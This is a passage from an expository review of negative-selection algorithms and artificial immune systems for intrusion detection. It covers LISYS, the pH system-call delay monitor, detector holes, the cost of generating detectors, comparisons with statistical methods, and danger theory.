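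This is only modest support for negative selection, because most of the reduction in false alarms seems to come from mechanisms that a plain list of normal connections can also use. It is also unclear whether memory detectors help. When Hofmeyr and Forrest replayed a simulated attack after three simulated months, LISYS detected 76 per cent of it, which they attributed to memory. Glickman and colleagues found that removing memory detectors made no significant difference, but their attacks came only a day apart, so ordinary detectors activated by one attack were probably still active during the next.

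### Slowing a program down

In *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, Somayaji and Forrest (2000) thought it infeasible to eliminate false positives completely, because normal behaviour keeps changing and some actions are ambiguous. For example, an edit to a configuration file may be part of an administrator's job or, if an outsider makes it, a break-in. They therefore looked for a response mild enough that a mistake would do little harm.

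Their system, pH, is named for process homeostasis, after the way a body keeps its internal conditions steady. It extends the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and monitors the system calls of every running program. When some of a program's last 128 calls were abnormal, pH delays the next one, and the delay doubles with each abnormal call among those 128. Ten abnormal calls multiply the basic delay by 1,024, and twenty by about a million. Users seldom notice the short delays. Long delays can outlast the time limits on network connections, which cuts off many attacks, or give an administrator time to step in.

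Somayaji and Forrest tested pH against three attacks that give an intruder administrator privileges, two on a remote-login program and one through sendmail. Delays hindered all three, but to stop them completely, pH also had to refuse requests to start another program from any process that had behaved too abnormally.

The system still needs a rule for when new behaviour counts as normal. If a program accumulates more scattered anomalies than a set limit, pH treats similar behaviour as normal in future. A low limit is easier on the user, but Somayaji and Forrest advised raising it to at least 20 once a machine had settled down, so that pH would not learn to treat attacks as normal. A burst of harmless anomalies can still stall a legitimate program, so they provided a manual override.

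Sana Security sold Primary Response, a product based on system-call monitoring, to protect servers. According to the 2008 retrospective, its first layer blocked code injection, in which an attacker makes a program run the attacker's code. A second layer blocked abnormal system calls that manipulated files. Unlike the group's own monitors, this layer also examined the calls' arguments, partly to reduce false positives. The product blocked calls instead of delaying them because most programs cope better with a failed file operation than with other failures. Its sale suggests that the approach was practical, but the retrospective gives no figures for its false positives.

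### Later judgements and the persistence of false alarms

Forrest and Beauchemin acknowledged in 2007 that false positives had been a persistent problem for anomaly detection and had kept it from being widely adopted. They added that no system had yet combined all the immune mechanisms they described.

The 2008 retrospective is more favourable about system calls. The group first tried short sequences only as a baseline, expecting to need something more elaborate, but the sequences worked and the group went on to study why. Forrest and colleagues were wary of comparisons between methods, because they had found that results depended more on the choice of data than on how normal behaviour was modelled, and that a researcher could easily skew a comparison by choosing data that favoured one method. The same caution applies to the group's early results, which came from a few programs and networks.

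They did not expect system-call monitoring to remain an exciting research frontier indefinitely, but thought the design principles behind it might last longer. By their account, diversity had been widely adopted, while adaptability and graduated responses, such as pH's delays, remained controversial. Designers had largely ignored the principles of using generic mechanisms against many threats and building systems that manage themselves.

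False alarms are still one of the primary barriers to deploying intrusion detection on networks, according to Ahmad and Ahmed (2026) in *BARS*. In their example, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of 10 million harmless connections a day produces 100,000 false alerts, far more than a typical security team can examine. Their method, which selects the traffic features that a detector uses, reduces false alarms by up to 32 per cent, which would still leave 68,000 a day in that example. Ahmad and Ahmed also note that detectors which model only normal traffic, as LISYS does, typically raise more false alarms than those trained on labelled attacks.

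LISYS raised only four false alarms a day in tests partly because the networks were small. Glickman and colleagues' laboratory network carried about 6,700 connection packets a day, so LISYS wrongly flagged about 0.06 per cent of them. At the same rate, a network with 10 million a day would have about 6,000 false alarms.

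## Objections to negative selection and artificial immune systems

False alarms are a problem for all anomaly detectors, but critics have also raised objections specific to negative selection. They argue that no set of detectors can catch certain nonself strings, that detectors take too long to generate, that statistical methods work better, and that the immunology behind the idea is outdated.

### Holes

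The four holes in the 1994 example arose from four self strings, but two self strings are enough to create holes. Suppose r is 3 and self consists of 0010 and 1011. The string 0011 starts with 001, like the first self string, and ends with 011, like the second. Any detector that matches 0011 must share one of those runs, so it also matches self and censoring removes it. The string 1010 is also a hole, because it starts like 1011 and ends like 0010. Twelve of the sixteen four-bit strings survive censoring as detectors, but none of them matches either hole.

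The two self strings have the same middle bits, and each hole joins the start of one to the end of the other. D'haeseleer and colleagues showed that two self strings can create holes this way whenever they agree in r − 1 adjacent positions. They also proved that any practical matching rule under which every detector matches the same number of strings can produce holes, not just r-contiguous matching.

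The number of holes depends heavily on r. For 250 random self strings of 32 bits with r = 8, D'haeseleer and colleagues counted about 518 million holes, or 12 per cent of all possible strings. A failure probability of 10 per cent is therefore impossible with these settings, however many detectors a site has. With r = 9, the holes fall to about 2.2 million, or 0.05 per cent, and 76 well-placed detectors are enough to reach a failure probability of 10 per cent. Their rule of thumb is to keep the number of self strings below 2<sup>r</sup>. The 250 strings already satisfy that rule at r = 8, where the limit is 256, so it is also important to count the holes exactly, as they further advised.

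These percentages are for random strings, which intruders do not write. D'haeseleer and colleagues pointed out that a virus, like the program it infects, consists of short pieces of machine code, so holes are more likely to hide a virus than to hide a random change.

One remedy they suggested is to give detectors different values of r. A few detectors with a small r can cover most of the nonself strings, and detectors with a larger r can fill the gaps. A detector whose r equals the length of the string matches only itself, so one can be made to fill any hole. Another remedy is for each site to rearrange the bits of every string in its own order before matching, which gives the sites different holes. They also argued that holes can be useful, because holes tend to resemble self and someone monitoring a running program may want to ignore small departures from its usual behaviour.

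The last two suggestions conflict. If a second site covers a hole at the first, a harmless deviation that the first site tolerates will set off an alarm at the second.

Stibor, Timmis and Eckert, in *On Permutation Masks in Hamming Negative Selection*, tested how rearranging the bits affects holes. They took 1,000 points clustered in a plane as self and wrote each point as 16 bits, eight for each coordinate. They used r-chunk detectors, which specify r bits at a fixed position and ignore the rest of the string. These leave fewer holes than ordinary detectors. With the bits in their original order and r between 8 and 10, the holes lay in and around the cluster, where new normal points would also be likely to fall. A random rearrangement scattered the holes across the plane and in some cases produced many more of them. Fifty random rearrangements gave similar results for this cluster and a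 banana-shaped one.

This is a serious problem for a single site, which loses its tolerance of near-normal data and gains blind spots elsewhere. It counts less against the original proposal, which relied on several sites covering one another's holes, because Stibor and colleagues examined only one arrangement at a time. However, the evidence for using several arrangements is slender, since rearrangement helped LISYS catch one more of its eight incidents.

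Holes are a defect when the system protects a stored file, because any change to the file matters. Mixing values of r can remove them, but this requires more detectors. For changing behaviour, Stibor and colleagues argued that holes are necessary, because a detector set without any would raise an alarm at every normal string missing from the training data. The holes help only if they fall where unseen normal data will fall. Whether they do depends on how the designer encodes the data as strings, and the matching rule does not guarantee it.

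### The cost of generating detectors

The number of random candidates the original method must generate grows exponentially with the size of self. For r-contiguous matching, D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman described a faster method that constructs valid detectors directly.

The program first marks every r-bit pattern that occurs in self at each position. Then, working from right to left, it counts the ways to complete each pattern without using a marked one. The final counts add up to the number of permitted detectors. To draw a detector at random, the program picks a number below that total and uses the counts to construct the corresponding detector bit by bit, so it never has to reject a candidate. In the group's example, with two six-bit self strings and r = 3, there are 32 permitted detectors, and number 17 is 011011.

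The running time grows in proportion to the number of self strings and detectors, so the group called the method linear. But the table of counts has an entry for each of the 2<sup>r</sup> patterns at each position, so it doubles whenever r increases by one. This is tolerable for short binary strings. At r = 20 the table has about a million entries per position, and the group used the method with r as high as 19 on a 3.2-megabyte program file. If r has to grow only enough to keep 2<sup>r</sup> above the number of self strings, the table grows roughly in proportion to that number.

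A large r makes this difficult. Stibor (2006), in *On the Appropriateness of Negative Selection for Anomaly Detection*, argued that r must be long enough to span a meaningful unit of the data. He noted that the signatures used to recognise network attacks are usually at least ten bytes (80 bits) long. With r = 80, the table would need about 10<sup>24</sup> entries per position.

Kim and Bentley had already run into this computational problem in practice. They thought the addresses and services recorded by LISYS were too little information to reveal many kinds of intrusion, so they described each connection by 33 fields and sorted the values of the continuous fields into up to ten ranges. Their data came from a public collection covering only 15 to 20 minutes of traffic. They chose 192 normal connections to outside mail servers, used 154 to generate detectors and kept 38 for testing.

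With r = 4, the program failed to find any valid detectors in a day. Kim and Bentley therefore raised r to 9. The program then took about 70 seconds to find a detector and 20 hours to find a set of 1,000. Averaged over five runs, these sets flagged between 14 and 16 per cent of the records from each of four simulated intrusions. They also flagged 12.6 per cent of the unseen normal connections, or about five of the 38.

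Kim and Bentley calculated that detecting 80 per cent of nonself would take 643,775,165 detectors, which their computer would need about 1,429 years to generate. This estimate deserves little weight. The 1994 formula gives about 71 million detectors for these settings, and it fits the data poorly, since it predicts that almost every candidate will survive censoring at r = 9, but more than half failed. The estimate also implies about 70 seconds per detector, which seems very long for comparing two or three candidates with 154 records, so the program may have been slow.

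The measured results are a stronger objection than the estimate, because the detectors flagged intrusions only slightly more often than normal traffic. The last hundred detectors added less than one percentage point to the detection rate for any of the four intrusions, so just generating detectors faster would probably not have made the system work. Kim and Bentley suspected that the normal and intrusive records overlapped.

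Kim and Bentley concluded that negative selection should only filter out invalid detectors, while clonal selection would produce the effective ones. In the body, clonal selection makes varied copies of the immune cells that recognise an invader, and a program can do the same with its most successful detectors. They considered this division of labour closer to biology, since the thymus removes dangerous cells but does not train good ones.

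Later work avoided most of this computation by not generating detectors at all. *Negative selection algorithms on strings with efficient training and linear-time classification* (Elberfeld and Textor, 2011) showed how to build an automaton, a machine that reads a string symbol by symbol, that classifies strings the same way as the complete set of detectors. Building it takes time proportional to the product of the number of self strings, their length, r and the alphabet size. For settings like Kim and Bentley's, that product is about 460,000. Checking a string then takes time proportional to its length.

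It is easy to see why this is possible for r-chunk detectors. The complete set flags a string exactly when the string contains an r-symbol pattern that no self string has at the same position. A program can therefore store the patterns that occur at each position in self and flag any string with a pattern not stored for its position. Ordinary r-contiguous detectors need a more complicated construction. Textor, in *Negative Selection Algorithms*, warns that his program for counting how many of these detectors match a string may still be too slow for large files and alphabets, although a simpler score often classifies strings about as well.

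This largely answers the objection about computation for the two most common kinds of string detector. But the algorithm loses much of its resemblance to the thymus, because it no longer generates candidates at random or discards those that match self. With r-chunk detectors, it does nearly the same thing as the 1996 system-call monitor. If all sites use the complete set of detectors with the same r, they also lose the variety that Forrest and her colleagues valued.

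### Comparisons with statistical methods

An algorithm that is practical to run may still detect anomalies poorly. The most damaging results concern a version of negative selection that replaces strings with points in space. Each record is a point with one coordinate per measurement, and each detector is a sphere that contains no normal point. A record that falls inside a sphere counts as an anomaly. Researchers introduced this version partly to avoid the heavy computation that string detectors require.

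Stibor tested a variant by Ji and Dasgupta, with spheres of varying size, on a public collection of network connections from 1999 with 41 measurements each. He compared it with the one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal examples; the Parzen window, which estimates how densely normal examples lie around a new point; and positive selection, which stores all the normal points and flags anything too far from them. He drew 20 samples, each with 9,727 normal connections and 39,256 attacks, and trained every method on the normal connections alone.

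| Method | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Negative selection, best setting | 2.66% | 0% |
| One-class support vector machine | 99.78% | 0.05% |
| Parzen window | 99.93% | 0% |
| Positive selection | 100% | 0% |

The false-alarm column is not very informative, because the test included the normal connections the methods had trained on, and a method that stores those connections can hardly flag them. But the gap in detection is too large to dismiss for this reason.

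Negative selection failed because it stopped too early. It had produced fewer than two spheres on average when its sampling test indicated that they covered 99 per cent of the space. Stibor blamed the imprecision of that test and the unfamiliar relation between a sphere's volume and its radius in many dimensions. Measuring coverage with random points also has a more general weakness. Attacks are not random, so a detector set can cover nearly all of the space and still miss them. The 1994 failure probability has the same weakness, since it refers to random nonself strings.

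The method did much better on small problems. One test was to identify carriers of a genetic disorder from four blood measurements. With a quarter of the normal samples for training, negative selection detected 58 per cent of carriers with 2.6 per cent false alarms. The support vector machine detected between 45 and 75 per cent, depending on its settings, with 5 to 14 per cent false alarms. Stibor concluded that negative selection outperformed the statistical methods on data of this kind.

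Stibor and Timmis, in *Comments on Real-Valued Negative Selection...*, tested the methods on images of handwritten digits, with 784 measurements each. They treated one digit at a time as normal and used separate images for testing. Negative selection never finished generating detectors, even when they cut the training set to 60 images. The support vector machine completed all its runs in under five minutes. At one setting it detected 69 per cent of the other digits with 7 per cent false alarms. Positive selection reached 77 per cent with under 6 per cent false alarms, but a single run took about two hours. Describing nonself seems to add little here, since storing the normal examples worked better.

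Stibor also complained that many published papers compared one version of negative selection with another, but none compared it with established methods from statistics or machine learning. Comparing versions can show that one improves on its predecessors, but it gives an engineer no reason to choose that version over a standard tool. Comparisons with outside methods have since become more common.

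A related criticism concerns the claim that negative selection learns from self alone, which was much of its original appeal. Stibor, Mohr and colleagues (2005), in *Is Negative Selection Appropriate for Anomaly Detection?*, found that the version with spheres needed examples of both normal and abnormal data to achieve high accuracy, while the one-class support vector machine needed only normal examples.

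The best reply to the performance objection comes from tests on strings. In *A comparative study of negative selection based anomaly detection in sequence data*, Textor (2012) used the efficient algorithms to compare string-based negative selection with other methods on 14 real-world datasets. The other methods included kernel methods (the family that includes support vector machines), finite state automata, and methods based on the frequencies of short sequences. Negative selection performed slightly better on average than any of them. Textor concluded that the widespread view that negative selection is uncompetitive may be wrong.

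These results are compatible with Stibor's, because the two researchers tested different algorithms on different data. Spherical detectors seem to be a poor choice for data with many measurements, while matching short runs of symbols seems to suit sequences. Textor helped develop the algorithms he tested, and their average lead was slight. His study still undermines any claim that negative selection can never compete. It gives less support to the 1994 method, which used a small random sample of detectors rather than the complete set.

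### Danger theory

The last objection concerns the biology. In 1994, the year the original algorithm was published, the immunologist Polly Matzinger proposed that the immune system responds to danger and not to foreignness as such. According to this danger theory, cells release alarm signals when they die from injury or infection, but not when they die normally. The signals activate the cells that present peptides to T cells, and a T cell that recognises a peptide does not attack unless the cell presenting it has been activated. The theory offers an explanation for why the body tolerates food, harmless gut bacteria and a fetus, all of which are foreign to it.

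Forrest and her colleagues partly anticipated this objection in their 1997 essay, which described the task as telling self from *dangerous* nonself. The 1994 algorithm cannot make that distinction. A detector that matches a changed file raises the same alarm whether a virus or a software update changed it.

According to danger theory, negative selection in the thymus is not enough to explain what the immune system attacks. This does not refute the algorithm, because its formulas for detectors and failure probability follow from string matching and do not depend on the thymus.

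The theory does weaken the analogy as an argument for the algorithm. If the body does not reject everything unfamiliar, its success is not evidence that a computer should. Kephart had reached a similar conclusion for practical reasons, and LISYS had already moved in this direction by relying on a human operator to confirm its alarms.

Copying danger theory more closely would mean finding a computer's equivalent of an injured cell. A crash or a sudden surge in network traffic might serve, but both can happen without an attack. A system that waits for such signs may also respond too late, and it would miss an intruder who quietly copies a file without damaging anything.
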